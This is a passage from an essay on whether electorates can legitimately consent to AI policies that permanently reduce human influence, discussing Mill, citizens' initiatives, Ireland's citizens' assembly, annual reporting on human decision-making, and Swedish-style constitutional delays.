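But a majority has a weaker right to make a permanent choice than a temporary one. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person may not sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up permanently. Many people reject this argument as paternalism, since the person harms only himself. That objection doesn't apply to an electorate that gives up its influence for good, because it also binds the minority who voted against and people too young to vote. An American who was ten in November 2026 can't vote for president until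 2036. If Korinek and Suh's faster scenario began now, AI would have mastered every human task by about 2031.

Every generation binds later ones to some extent, by borrowing money, building cities and burning coal. Restricting AI would bind them too, because they would inherit a poorer country and perhaps fewer cures. But later voters could usually lift the restriction and let growth resume, while voters who had lost their influence could not vote to get it back. This difference would matter less if a country that slowed down fell permanently behind its rivals.

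Voters who know that AI is reducing human influence can reasonably choose prosperity for a few years at a time. Their consent would cover policies that the next electorate could still undo.

### Separate votes, published measures and delays

A separate vote on AI policy would deal directly with issue bundling. In the example of 100 voters, limits would pass by 60 to 40 whichever party was in office. Besley and Coate make this case, with caveats, for citizens' initiatives, which let people put a law on the ballot. Americans used them in November 2026 to pass more than 40 measures restricting data centres.

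The United States has no national referendums, however, and a company that loses a local vote can build elsewhere. Companies can also use ballot measures. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million on a California measure that let them keep treating their drivers as contractors, and it passed with 59% of the vote. A yes-or-no question also works better for a data centre than for a gradual loss of influence.

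Citizens' assemblies could prepare the question. These are groups of ordinary people, chosen to be representative, who hear evidence and discuss an issue at length. Ireland set one up in 2016 to consider abortion, which its main parties had long avoided. The assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. Assemblies are expensive, but AI could make them cheaper. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which an AI system wrote statements of a group's common position, and participants preferred them to those written by people. For an assembly on AI policy, it would be safer to pay human moderators.

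A government could help voters know how much influence people still have by reporting each year on the labour share and on how many major decisions people make in large companies. But *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* shows that voters can end up worse off when they know more, because politicians adapt to what voters know. If voters tracked the number of decisions that people make, companies could pay someone to sign whatever the AI system recommended, and the government could report that human influence was steady even as it fell.

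Delays could protect later voters. In Sweden, parliament has to pass a constitutional change twice, with a general election in between. Countries could apply the same rule to AI policies that would be hard to reverse, such as automating the army, so that voters could remove the government before the second decision. An unelected body could also impose delays. Maskin and Tirole argue in *The Politician and the Judge* that officials who face re-election may pander to public opinion and neglect minorities. People too young to vote are even easier to neglect. But a body that voters can't remove would itself reduce their influence, so it should probably only be able to delay decisions.

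These rules apply only to formal decisions, and much of the loss of human influence would happen without one. For example, Parliament would never vote on whether the last tax inspectors should retire. But a law could require the tax office to keep enough trained people to run without AI. The cost would appear in the budget every year, and voters could decide whether it was worth paying.
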